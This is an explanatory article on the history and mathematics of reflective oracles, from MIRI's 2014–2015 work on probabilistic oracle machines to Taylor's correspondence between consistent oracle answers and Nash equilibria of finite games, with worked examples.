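# Probabilistic oracle machines and Nash equilibria: the 2015 draft behind the reflective oracles papers

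## The problem of mutual prediction and the first proposals, 2013 to 2014

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that can consult the same device. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, developed the idea in 2014 and 2015 to describe ideal reasoners that share a world with other reasoners as capable as themselves. In February 2015 Jessica Taylor posted a draft, written with Benja Fallenstein, which shows that consistent answers from such a device correspond to the equilibria of a game. Taylor contributed this correspondence. Fallenstein had already defined the oracle and proved that it exists, and Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, had proposed the program-based version that the draft uses.

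### Programs, oracles and games

A Turing machine is an idealised computer program with unlimited time and memory. It follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same result, though it may run forever. An oracle is an imaginary attachment that answers a fixed kind of question in one step, even if no program could work out the answer. Alan Turing introduced this idea too, according to Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]*, and his example was the halting oracle, which tells whether a given program will ever stop. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a probabilistic oracle machine as a Turing machine that can also flip coins of any rational bias and call an oracle whose answers may be random.

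A game here consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a utility for each player from every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Matching Pennies is the standard example of why the probabilities matter. Players A and B each choose heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better to switch. If A instead plays heads with probability q, B wins with probability q by playing tails and with probability 1 − q by playing heads. Unless q is 1/2, B has a single best reply, and A would then do better by switching to match it. The same reasoning applies to B, so the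 only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains the randomising as protection against an opponent who can predict you. It also records a dispute over whether mixed strategies mean that players really toss coins or only describe what their opponents are unsure about.

### Two programs that read each other

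Suppose the players, A and B, are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has a copy of the other's source code. (Kleene's second recursion theorem, the result behind programs that print their own text, guarantees that two programs can contain each other's code.) If each tries to predict the other in the obvious way, by running its code, then A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and so on forever, so neither program ever makes a choice.

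A cleverer method than simulation would not help. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that both programs are deterministic, so A either definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails. If A plays heads, B predicts this and plays tails. A predicts that in turn and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that A plays tails leads to the same contradiction. The argument holds however the programs make their predictions, as long as the predictions are definite and correct and both players act on them.

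No deterministic predictor can be right about every program that can consult it, because a program can query the predictor for its own output and then output the opposite of the prediction. This argument is called diagonalization.

A player with a halting oracle can determine what any ordinary Turing machine does by asking the oracle whether the machine halts and, if it does, running it to the end. This method fails when the opponent also has a halting oracle, because the opponent is then no longer an ordinary Turing machine. A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines with halting oracles, but not about players who have the stronger oracle themselves, and the same problem recurs with every stronger oracle. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent, has the same kind of limitation. Its hypotheses are computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable,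 so it cannot model a world that contains another AIXI.

The economist Ken Binmore had already described the problem in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). He imagined Turing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, before they play. Binmore granted that a universal Turing machine can run any opponent's program. But in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he argued that it cannot predict everything its opponents will do and also "participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. In *Common reasoning in games*, Cubitt and Sugden (2014) trace that conclusion to the infinite regress of machines simulating one another.

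Binmore had already rejected the easy solution of assuming that every opponent reasons exactly as oneself does. In a passage quoted in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), he says that a rational player should also be able to exploit an opponent who plays badly, which requires predicting that particular opponent.

Christiano and Fallenstein both co-wrote *Robust Cooperation*, which avoids the regress in a different way. The paper studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program named FairBot cooperates if and only if there is a proof, in the formal theory of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it, so it does not need to run its opponent. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection might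 also seem consistent with their definitions. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to the two programs' definitions to show that both proofs of cooperation exist.

This works because the two players have an outcome to agree on, which Matching Pennies does not offer. FairBot and its relatives are deterministic, so whenever two such programs play Matching Pennies, one of them loses and would have won with the other choice. Programs that play such games therefore need some source of randomness.

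### The price of mixed strategies

Classical game theory lets players randomize by choosing mixed strategies. A correct prediction of the opponent is then a probability, and in Matching Pennies a prediction of "heads with probability 50%" gives a player no reason to do anything that would make it false. More generally, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

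Fallenstein and colleagues objected that game theory requires an explicit list of players, which it treats as special objects that choose probability distributions. In the physical world, a player is an ordinary object, no more fundamental than a rock or a cloud, and an agent trying to predict its environment does not receive a list of which parts are players. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the randomising without requiring a list of players.

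### Topological truth predicates

Fallenstein's first attempt was *Topological truth predicates*, posted on 15 November 2014 and now on the AI Alignment Forum. It starts from the ideal of a perfect Bayesian agent. Such an agent may be unsure which possible world it lives in, but it knows everything that happens in each candidate world, because otherwise it could not calculate expected utilities. If the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, and the agent is unsure only about the starting state, it must work out the entire history that follows from every possible starting state. That history includes the agent's own behaviour, since the agent is a pattern in the grid.

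No real agent could do this, as Fallenstein acknowledges. The argument for the idealisation is that it removes irrelevant complications and shows which difficulties come from which features of reality. Diagonalization, for example, remains a difficulty even with unlimited computing power. The hope was to model perfect Bayesian agents that can reason about equally powerful agents, including a variant of AIXI that can reason about worlds containing other instances of itself.

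An agent could easily choose well if it could look up whether any sentence about its world is true, but Tarski's undefinability theorem rules this out. A language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain a truth predicate for all its own sentences, because it would then also contain a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood. Fallenstein instead used a function θ that takes two sentences, φ and ψ, that cannot both be true, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number is 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and any value in that range if neither is. The sentences may mention θ. In the imagined world, agents can build an oracle that returns "true" on the pair with probability θ(φ, ψ).

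An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, a and b. Let φ be "action a has strictly higher expected utility than action b", and let ψ be the reverse. The agent calls the oracle on this pair, takes b if the answer is "true", and takes a otherwise. The oracle answers "true" with probability 0 when a is better and probability 1 when b is better, so the agent always takes the better action. In a tie the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions have the same expected utility. The agent compares what each action would cause, so it follows causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility.

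For this to be consistent, the sentences must meet a topological condition. Fallenstein calls a choice of all the values of θ an assignment. The set of assignments that make φ true must be open, and so must the set of those that make ψ true. That is, if φ is true under one assignment, it must also be true under every assignment that nearly agrees with it on some finite list of pairs.

A version of the liar paradox shows why this condition matters. Let φ be "θ(φ, ψ) is greater than 1/2" and ψ be "θ(φ, ψ) is less than 1/2". If the value is above 1/2, φ is true and the rule requires the value to be 0. If it is below 1/2, ψ is true and the rule requires it to be 1. At exactly 1/2, neither sentence is true, so the rule requires nothing and the value is consistent. But if ψ is instead "θ(φ, ψ) is 1/2 or less", it is also true at 1/2, where the rule now requires a value of 1, so no value is consistent.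 The condition excludes this ψ because it is true at 1/2 but false at any higher value.

To show that consistent values exist for all permitted pairs together, Fallenstein maps each assignment θ to the set of all assignments whose values are correct about θ. An assignment that belongs to its own set is correct about itself. Kakutani's fixed point theorem gives conditions under which a map from points to sets has such a point, and because there are infinitely many pairs of sentences, the proof needs the theorem's infinite-dimensional generalisation. The openness condition ensures that a required value of 1 carries over to the limit, because if a sequence of assignments converges to one that makes ψ true, then from some stage onwards they all make ψ true. The usual proof that Nash equilibria exist relies on the same kind of theorem. So did an earlier proposal of Christiano's, a reflection principle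 for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, which Fallenstein credits as the other main inspiration.

The resemblance to Nash's result was deliberate. According to the post, agents of this kind will play a Nash equilibrium if they know enough about one another, and each equilibrium of a finite game results from some assignment. In the comments, a reader, cousin_it, asked whether the oracle therefore determines which of several equilibria is played, and whether the agents would defect in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein answered yes to both, but added that the defection was not meant as a desirable feature. This framework does not preserve FairBot's cooperation.

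This approach required a great deal of set theory. Fallenstein's sentences are written in the language of set theory with one added symbol for θ, so they can describe almost any world that mathematics can specify. But a sentence of set theory is true or false only in some structure, and the proof requires that structure to be a set. Fallenstein therefore assumed a Grothendieck universe, a set so large that it is a model of set theory, with the same real numbers inside it as outside. The standard axioms cannot prove that such a universe exists. It exists if and only if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach.

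A sentence that never mentions θ is true under every assignment or under none. Both cases satisfy the openness condition, so θ settles the truth of every ordinary sentence of set theory in the chosen universe. For sentences that do mention θ, the information is weaker, since a value of 1 rules out φ without establishing ψ. An agent comparing two actions needs only this weaker information, so the ability to settle set theory seems unnecessary for it.

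### Christiano's comment

Christiano thought the model was nice, but he worried in a comment under Fallenstein's post that "not many people will be able to wrap their head around it" in that format. He offered a presentation closer to computer science, which he had discussed with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. He vaguely recalled the idea when he read Fallenstein's post and found it in his old emails. MIRI (2013) had announced a workshop on logic, probability and reflection for 3 to 24 April that year, and listed Taylor, then at Stanford, and Fallenstein, then at the University of Vienna, for its first part.

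In Christiano's version, the oracle answers questions about programs. It takes the description of a probabilistic oracle machine M and a whole number n that sets the precision, and it returns a rational number, possibly a random one, within 1/n of an interval. The interval runs from the probability that M outputs 1 to one minus the probability that M outputs 0, where M runs with this same oracle. If M is certain to output 0 or 1, the interval is a single point, and the oracle's answer estimates the probability that M outputs 1. If M might run forever, the width of the interval is the probability that it does. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the interval is 0.3 to 0.5, and with n = 10 the oracle may return any rational number from 0.2 to 0.6.

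Christiano's comment said that he thought such an oracle exists and would reproduce the results on Nash equilibria, but it gave no proof. The set theory might be dispensable because a run that halts has called the oracle only finitely many times, so "M outputs 1 with probability greater than p" stays true under any small enough change in the oracle's answers. This is the openness that Fallenstein had to impose on sentences by hand, and it holds automatically for programs.

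Another commenter, Daniel Dewey, asked to see the approach worked out for computer scientists without a strong mathematical background. Fallenstein did this in a separate post, using a simpler question for the oracle to answer. By 25 January 2015, ten weeks after the post on truth predicates, Fallenstein (2015) had presented a new version of the result in *Multibit reflective oracles*.

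## Defining the oracle and proving that it exists, 2014 to January 2015

Fallenstein replaced Christiano's numerical estimates with a yes-or-no question. The oracle O receives the source code of a probabilistic oracle machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It answers 1 or 0 according to whether M, run with this same oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The first version gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability one and output 0 or 1 whatever oracle they run with, even an oracle whose answers are false. The rules for a pair (M, p) were:

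- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, with any odds.
- If M might fail to halt with some oracle, or might output something else, the oracle always answers 0.

An oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules about machines that use that same oracle. Since its answers may be random, an oracle is defined by the probability that it answers 1 for each pair (M, p). Calls are independent, so two identical calls can produce different answers.

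A program can recover Christiano's estimates from yes-or-no answers. It asks about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range, so ten questions narrow the probability to within 1/1000. If the true probability equals one of the thresholds, the oracle may answer that question randomly. The search still converges on the right value, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. But no program can use the oracle to establish that a probability is exactly p, and this blocks diagonalization.

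### The liar machine

In this setting, the program that does the opposite of what is predicted for it becomes M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). M queries the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

Only x = 1/2 is consistent, as in the liar paradox for truth predicates. If x is below 1/2, the rules require it to be 1, and if x is above 1/2, they require it to be 0. At x = 1/2, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules permit any answer, including a fair coin toss. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

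The required odds depend on the machine. If M asks about the threshold 0.9 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.1, so that M returns 1 with probability 0.9. For some machines, more than one set of odds works. A machine that repeats the oracle's answer, M = O(M, 1/2), is consistent with an oracle that always answers 1, always answers 0, or tosses a fair coin. So if reflective oracles exist, there is more than one.

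### A fixed point in one dimension

For the liar machine M alone, an oracle is a single number x between 0 and 1. The choice of x determines how M behaves, and therefore which answer correctly describes M. If x is below 1/2, the correct answer is 1, and if x is above 1/2, it is 0. This gives a map from x to a new value, and a consistent oracle is a fixed point, an x that the map sends to itself.

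Suppose the map may have only one value at each x, say 1 when x is at most 1/2 and 0 when x is greater. Then no point maps to itself, because the graph jumps over the diagonal, the line where output equals input, without touching it. Changing the rule for ties does not solve the problem in general. Tossing a fair coin in a tie works for this machine but fails for the liar machine with threshold 0.9, where the tie comes at x = 0.1 and the map would send 0.1 to 0.5.

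The solution is to send each x to the set of all correct answers. At 1/2 every answer is correct, so the set there is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The graph is now an unbroken line, flat at height 1, then vertical at x = 1/2, then flat at height 0. It has to cross the diagonal, and does so where x and the answer are both 1/2. With threshold 0.9 the vertical stretch moves to x = 0.1, and the crossing moves with it.

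### The proof for all machines

A full oracle must answer questions about every machine at once, and each machine's behaviour may depend on the answers about other machines. The existence theorem (Theorem 2.1 in the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues) extends the one-dimensional argument to infinitely many dimensions. Fallenstein had already proved the theorem for the first version of the oracle, as follows.

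There are countably many pairs (M, p), and an oracle assigns each one a number between 0 and 1. An oracle is therefore a point in a cube with one dimension per pair. The cube is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is also compact, so every sequence of oracles has a subsequence that converges, pair by pair, to an oracle.

As with truth predicates, Fallenstein maps each oracle O to the set f(O) of all oracles that correctly describe what machines do when they run with O. An oracle is reflective if it belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists if every f(O) is nonempty, convex and closed, and the graph of f is closed.

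Each set f(O) is nonempty, convex and closed. O determines the probability that each M returns 1, and for each pair the rules then require the answer 1, require the answer 0, or require nothing. So f(O) is a box with a single permitted value in some dimensions and the whole interval in the others, and any such box has these three properties.

A closed graph means that correct descriptions stay correct in the limit. If oracles Oₙ converge to O, each O′ₙ correctly describes Oₙ, and the descriptions O′ₙ converge to O′, then O′ must correctly describe O. For example, suppose a machine M returns 1 with probability 0.3 when it runs with O, and let p be 0.5, so that O′ has to answer 0. Since M halts with probability one, it halts within some number of steps, say 1,000, with probability above 0.9. In that time it can make at most 1,000 oracle calls, drawn from a finite list of possible questions.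 For large enough n, Oₙ and O differ by less than 0.0001 on every question in the list, so the chance that the difference affects the run is below 0.1. With Oₙ, therefore, M returns 1 with probability below 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. A correct O′ₙ answers 0, and so does the limit O′. The same argument works whenever the probability is above or below p, however small the gap.

Kakutani's theorem then gives an oracle that belongs to its own set. The proof also covers cases where some answers are fixed in advance. The oracles with those answers still form a convex and compact set, and a fixed point exists as long as every oracle in that set has a correct description also in the set. Fallenstein wanted this stronger form to show that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game results from some reflective oracle.

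The argument gives no way to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe the 2015 version of the proof as non-constructive and note that it uses the axiom of choice. Taylor's approach using Nash equilibria is more concrete for finite sets of questions, and a later proof produces a limit-computable oracle.

### Machines that might not halt

The closed-graph argument relied on M halting with probability one, and the first version of the oracle guaranteed this by excluding all other machines. But because the oracle always answers 0 about excluded machines, its answers can reveal which machines they are. Let T be any ordinary program, possibly one that flips coins, and let T′ be a machine that runs T and outputs 1 if T halts. Suppose the oracle is asked about T′ with p = 0. If T halts with probability one, T′ returns 1 with probability one, and the answer is 1. Otherwise T′ is excluded,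 and the answer is 0. Fallenstein included the rule of answering 0 so that a planned variant of AIXI could filter out models of the world that might never produce a result.

The rule gives the oracle more power than a halting oracle has. A halting oracle can settle statements of the form "there is an n such that...", because a program can search for n and stop when it finds one. Fallenstein's rule also settles statements of the form "for every m there is an n such that...". An example is the statement that there are infinitely many twin primes: for every m there is an n greater than m such that n and n + 2 are both prime. Build a machine that picks m at random, with some chance of picking each number, then searches for a suitable n and outputs 1 when it finds one. This machine halts with probability one if and only if the statement is true. Fallenstein worked out in a comment that deciding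 which machines to exclude takes exactly the power of a double halting oracle, which is a halting oracle for machines that have a halting oracle themselves. (The comment has the two quantifiers the wrong way round in one place, but the machine it describes tests the form given here.)

The halting requirement also made the oracle awkward to use. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that treats every program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. The natural way to build a version of it for oracle machines is to write a machine that picks a hypothesis at random and runs it, then ask the oracle about that machine. But the machine had to halt, or keep producing output, with every possible oracle. If it kept picking until a hypothesis passed the oracle's test, a false oracle could reject every hypothesis, and the machine would search forever. Fallenstein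 avoided this by having the machine pick only one hypothesis and output zeros forever if it failed the test.

Christiano asked whether the requirement was necessary. He remembered that the results still held if the oracle could arbitrarily assign the probability of not halting, and he thought that Brouwer's fixed point theorem would then be enough. Brouwer's theorem is simpler than Kakutani's and applies to continuous single-valued maps. Christiano considered the probability that a machine will output 1 from its current state. If the next step is an oracle call, this probability is a continuous function of the probability of each answer and the probabilities of outputting 1 from the two possible next states.

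Fallenstein replied that questions with an exact threshold seem to need Kakutani's theorem, unless one tolerates small errors. For example, suppose a machine N puts a question to the oracle and returns the answer, and a second question asks whether N returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The correct answer to the second question is 0 when the oracle answers 1 to the first with probability below 1/2, and 1 when that probability is above 1/2. No continuous single-valued map can make this jump. Agents that choose the better of two actions face the same difficulty, because the best choice can switch abruptly when the two are almost equally good. Fallenstein was willing to drop the halting requirement, however, since machines that needed the extra power could have a separate double halting oracle for ordinary programs.

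### Filling in the missing probability

In the post of 25 January 2015, Fallenstein removed the requirement by adding a second function, eval, to the oracle. It assigns every machine a complete output distribution, even if the machine sometimes runs forever without producing output. The oracle then compares p with the probability that eval gives, rather than with the actual probability. Appendix B of the 2015 paper uses the same method for machines that output a single bit, so that eval(M) is just a number between 0 and 1. This number must be consistent with running M one step at a time:

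- If M has halted with output 1, eval(M) is 1, and if it has halted with output 0, eval(M) is 0.
- If the next step is an ordinary computation that leads to state N, eval(M) equals eval(N).
- If the next step is a coin flip, eval(M) is the average of the values for the two states that can follow, weighted by the odds of the coin.
- If the next step is an oracle call that returns 1 with probability q, eval(M) = (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where N is the state after the answer 0 and N′ is the state after the answer 1.

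If M is stuck in a loop that always returns to the same state, the only condition is that eval(M) equals eval(M), so any value will do. In general, applying the conditions over more and more steps gives the bounds

P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0),

where M ≠ 0 includes the case in which M never halts. This is the interval in Christiano's comment, which ran from 0.3 to 0.5 for the example machine. If that machine's eval is 0.4, the oracle answers 1 for every p below 0.4 and 0 for every p above it. For a machine that halts with probability one and outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds coincide, and the oracle behaves as in the original definition.

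The existence proof also becomes shorter. As in Christiano's argument, the conditions on eval are equations between continuously varying quantities, so they still hold in the limit of a sequence, and there is no need to consider how long M runs. Only the comparison between eval(M) and p is discontinuous. If the limit of eval(M) is above p, then eval(M) is above p from some stage of the sequence onwards. The answers are all 1 from that stage, so their limit is also 1.

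The new oracle does not determine whether programs halt. If T never halts, eval(T′) may be anything from 0 to 1, so an answer of 1 about T′ does not show that T halts. Leike and colleagues proved that no program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

Later papers differ on how consistent the answers must be when a machine might not halt. Leike and colleagues let the oracle answer arbitrarily for any p between the two bounds. For the example machine, it could answer 0 at p = 0.35 and 1 at p = 0.45, although no probability is both below 0.35 and above 0.45. A binary search may then end at a random point, so Leike and colleagues use the average of the possible end points. Wyeth and colleagues instead require a single value at which the answers switch from 1 to 0, as eval does, and call such oracles "step reflective oracles".

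### From many bits to one

The January 2015 post also allowed machines to write an endless string of bits. A query there compares a threshold with the probability that M's output starts with a given string. An answer of 1 means that the threshold is above the probability, the reverse of the convention in the other texts. This setup makes a version of Solomonoff induction easy to define. A machine picks a program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and runs it without checking anything first. If the program stops producing output, eval supplies a distribution for the remaining bits. Multibit oracles are no more powerful than single-bit ones, because a colleague of Fallenstein's had shown how to construct the former from the latter, though the construction needed three tricks.

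A later post, *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, gave a simpler method. Each hypothesis is a machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one. The oracle then gives the probability of each next bit, and the probability of a longer string is the product of these probabilities. For example, the probability of 011 is the probability that the first bit is 0, times the probability that a 1 follows 0, times the probability that a 1 follows 01. In the version for AIXI, the input is the history of actions and observations, plus the bits of the next observation produced so far.

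*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) still uses this form. Its queries consist of a machine, a history of bits and a threshold. The threshold at which the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 also determines how the probability of not halting is divided between the two possible next bits.

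## Turning oracle queries into players: the equivalence and the February 2015 draft

In the comments under Fallenstein's post introducing the yes-or-no oracle, Taylor suggested studying a smaller version of the problem, partly because it would be easier to teach. This version has a finite set of programs that always halt and that query the oracle only about one another. It can still express the liar paradox and some problems with several agents. Once every call the programs might make is listed, the conditions on the oracle's answers use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and a step from 0 to 1 that may take any value at the jump. Taylor expected that brute-force search and polynomial solving would find the answers, much as they find Nash equilibria.

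Fallenstein had also been considering a finite version, as a route to a counterpart of AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. Fallenstein pointed out that the programs must be certain to halt, not just halt with probability one. A program that asks the oracle a query picked at random from the infinite list of all queries halts with probability one, but no finite list covers all the queries it might ask. In the same comment, Fallenstein wondered whether the finite problem could be reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium of some finite game. After more thought, Taylor found such a game.

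### One player for each query

In Taylor's game, each query (M, p) becomes a player with two actions, 0 and 1, which are the two answers the oracle can give. The payoffs are:

- Action 0 always pays p.
- Action 1 pays the probability that M returns 1 when the other players' actions serve as the answers to M's oracle calls.

The player's mixed strategy is the oracle's probability of answering 1. Suppose p is 0.5 and M returns 1 with probability 0.7, given how the other players behave. Action 1 gives a utility of 0.7 and action 0 gives 0.5, so the player's best reply is 1, which is also the correct answer. If M returns 1 with probability 0.3, the best reply is 0, also the correct answer. If the probability is exactly 0.5, both actions give the same utility and the player may mix them in any proportion, just as the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

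A player's best replies are therefore the correct answers to its query. In a Nash equilibrium every player gives a best reply, so the players are in equilibrium exactly when every answer is correct. This explains why the existence proofs for reflective oracles and for Nash equilibria are so similar. Taylor added that games can also be converted into queries, and that the full oracle, with its infinite list of queries, seems to correspond to a game with countably many players.

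### The dispute over repeated calls

A finite game must specify payoffs for every combination of definite actions. In each combination, the player for a query (N, q) has chosen either 0 or 1, so M gets the same answer every time it makes that query. Taylor accepted this consequence and stipulated that repeated queries within one run of a program return the same value, so the program should cache the first answer and reuse it.

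Fallenstein liked the simplicity of having one player per query but thought that caching conflicted with the purpose of the oracle. As with the truth predicates, Fallenstein imagined agents that build oracle devices in their world and use them to compare actions. Suppose two such agents, A and B, play Matching Pennies, and B wins if their choices differ. A makes one oracle call and acts on the answer. B makes the same call and does the opposite of what A would do given that answer. If caching forces the two calls to agree, B wins every time, so A's way of choosing is no longer optimal. If the calls are independent, B only gets a fresh sample from the same distribution, which tells it nothing about A's actual choice.

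Taylor replied that the game requires answers to match only within the run of a single program, because the payoffs depend on how one program behaves given fixed answers. The two players of Matching Pennies are different programs, so the oracle can give them different answers to the same question. Each player also needs only one oracle call, to find out whether the opponent plays heads with probability above 1/2.

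This reply works if each player runs separately. But in Fallenstein's setting, a single program simulates the whole world, including both players and their devices. Both calls then happen within one run, so caching would give B the answer that A received.

Fallenstein considered two ways to keep the calls independent. One was to create a separate player for every point at which a program might call the oracle. But players answering the same query could then use different odds, in which case they would not describe a single oracle. For example, if N is a fair coin toss and the threshold is 1/2, one player could always answer 1 and another always 0, and both would be giving best replies. Fallenstein noted that there are equilibria in which players answering the same query agree, but proving this takes an additional result, and the standard equilibrium-finding algorithms might need changes to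 find them.

The other idea kept one player per query but let the player choose the oracle's odds directly, as a number x between 0 and 1. The player would receive x times the probability that M returns 1, plus (1 − x) times p. (The formula in the comment swaps the two weights.) Economists already use games with continuous choices, for instance to model auction bids, so Fallenstein hoped to find a suitable existence theorem in a textbook. But Fallenstein then noticed that changing x also changes the oracle, which can change how M behaves. For example, the liar machine M = 1 − O(M, 1/2) returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so its player receives x(1 − x) + (1 − x)/2. This payoff is highest at x = 1/4, but the only correct value is 1/2.

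### The draft of 6 February 2015

Taylor announced the draft on the forum under the username jessicata (2015), in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*. The short post links to the draft, which Taylor was still working on with Fallenstein. Taylor wrote that the paper introduces probabilistic oracle machines and shows that they are "equivalent with Nash equilibria". According to the post, this argument comes from an earlier comment by Taylor, and Christiano first suggested this variant of reflective oracles in a comment. Taylor invited criticism and said that a later version might go to a conference.

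The announcement contains no mathematics, so it doesn't show how the draft handled repeated calls. The paper that Fallenstein and colleagues published later that year makes all calls independent, as Fallenstein wanted, while keeping the game finite. It does this by giving each query extra players, whose actions serve as independent samples of the oracle's answer.

### The published construction

Theorem 5.1 of the paper applies to a finite set of n queries that is closed and bounded. A set is closed if the machines in it query the oracle only about members of the set, whatever answers they receive. It is bounded if, for some number B, no machine in it makes more than B oracle calls in one run, whatever the answers. For any such set, the theorem gives a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the strategies of the first n players are correct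 odds for the n queries.

These n are the main players, one for each query, as in Taylor's game. Every main player also has B copy players and B auxiliary players. The auxiliary players ensure that each copy uses the same mixed strategy as its main player. Because players randomise independently, the B copies provide B independent samples of the oracle's answer to that query, enough for any machine in the set.

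A main player still receives p for action 0. For action 1, the payoff is based on the probability that the machine returns 1, written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the oracle's answers. Suppose a machine makes the same call twice and returns 1 if the answers differ. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 2x(1 − x) = 2x − 2x². The main player's payoff for action 1 is 2 if the first copy plays 1, minus 2 if both copies play 1. In any single play this payoff is 0 or 2, but its average is 2x − 2x², the machine's probability of returning 1, as long as both copies play 1 with probability x.

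### Why the copies must match

The paper forces a copy player to match its main player by having it play a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player. The table lists the copy player's payoff first and the auxiliary player's second.

| Copy's action | Auxiliary's action | Payoffs if main plays 0 | Payoffs if main plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
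| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The copy player gets a payoff of 1 whenever its action matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player gets a payoff of 1 only when its action matches the main player's and the copy player's action does not.

Let q be the probability that the main player plays 1, and let s be the probability that the copy does. If the auxiliary player plays 1, it wins when the main player plays 1 and the copy plays 0, which has probability q(1 − s). If it plays 0, it wins with probability (1 − q)s. The difference between the two is

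q(1 − s) − (1 − q)s = q − s.

If the copy plays 1 with probability s below q, the auxiliary player's only best reply is to play 1 every time. The copy does best by matching it, so s must be 1, which cannot be below q. If s is above q, the auxiliary player always plays 0 and the copy matches it, so s must be 0, which cannot be above q. Therefore s = q in equilibrium. Lemma A.1 in the paper proves the same result by treating q = 0, q = 1 and the values in between as separate cases.

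The main player cannot exploit its copies, because their odds stay fixed when it compares its two actions. This removes the problem Fallenstein had noticed with continuous choices, where a player that deviated also changed the answers its own machine received.

### Two worked examples

The two examples below are original calculations that apply these constructions. They do not come from the paper.

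The first is the liar machine, which makes one call, about itself, at threshold 1/2. Taylor's comment describes machines whose calls other players answer, so it does not specify how to handle a machine that makes a call about its own query. Suppose the player's own action answers the call. If the player chooses 1, the machine receives the answer 1 and returns 0, so action 1 has a payoff of 0. Action 0 has a payoff of 1/2, so the player always chooses it, and the resulting oracle always answers 0. But the machine then always returns 1, so the correct answer is 1, and the game's only equilibrium gives a wrong oracle.

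With one query and one call, Theorem 5.1 gives 1 × (2 × 1 + 1) = 3 players. The copy now answers the machine's call. If the copy plays 1 with probability s, the main player's payoff is 1 − s from action 1 and still 1/2 from action 0. Since s = q in equilibrium, the main player compares 1 − q with 1/2. As before, only q = 1/2 is consistent, because at any other value one action would have a higher payoff and the player would always choose it. The auxiliary player must also toss a fair coin, because otherwise the copy would prefer one action.

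In the second example a machine asks about itself at threshold 1/2 twice. It returns 0 if both answers are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. There is one query and B is 2, so the game has five players: the main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. Action 1 pays the main player 0 if both copies play 1, and 1 in every other case. In equilibrium each copy plays 1 with probability q, so the average payoff is 1 − q². By the same reasoning as for the liar machine, the main player must be indifferent between its actions, so

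1 − q² = 1/2, which gives q = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

If the machine cached its first answer, the two answers would always be equal. It would then return 0 whenever the answer was 1, as the liar machine does, and the oracle would answer 1 with probability 1/2. So whether repeated queries are cached or independent changes which oracles count as reflective.

### Computing the answers

Fallenstein and colleagues present Theorem 5.1 as a more elementary existence proof for this special case, and as a way to construct the oracle by applying any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria to the game and reading off the oracle's answers. The proof avoids infinite-dimensional spaces but relies on Nash's theorem for the existence of an equilibrium. As of the 2008 survey *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, the only known proofs of that theorem for games with three or more players used fixed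 points. For two players, the Lemke–Howson algorithm gives a direct proof.

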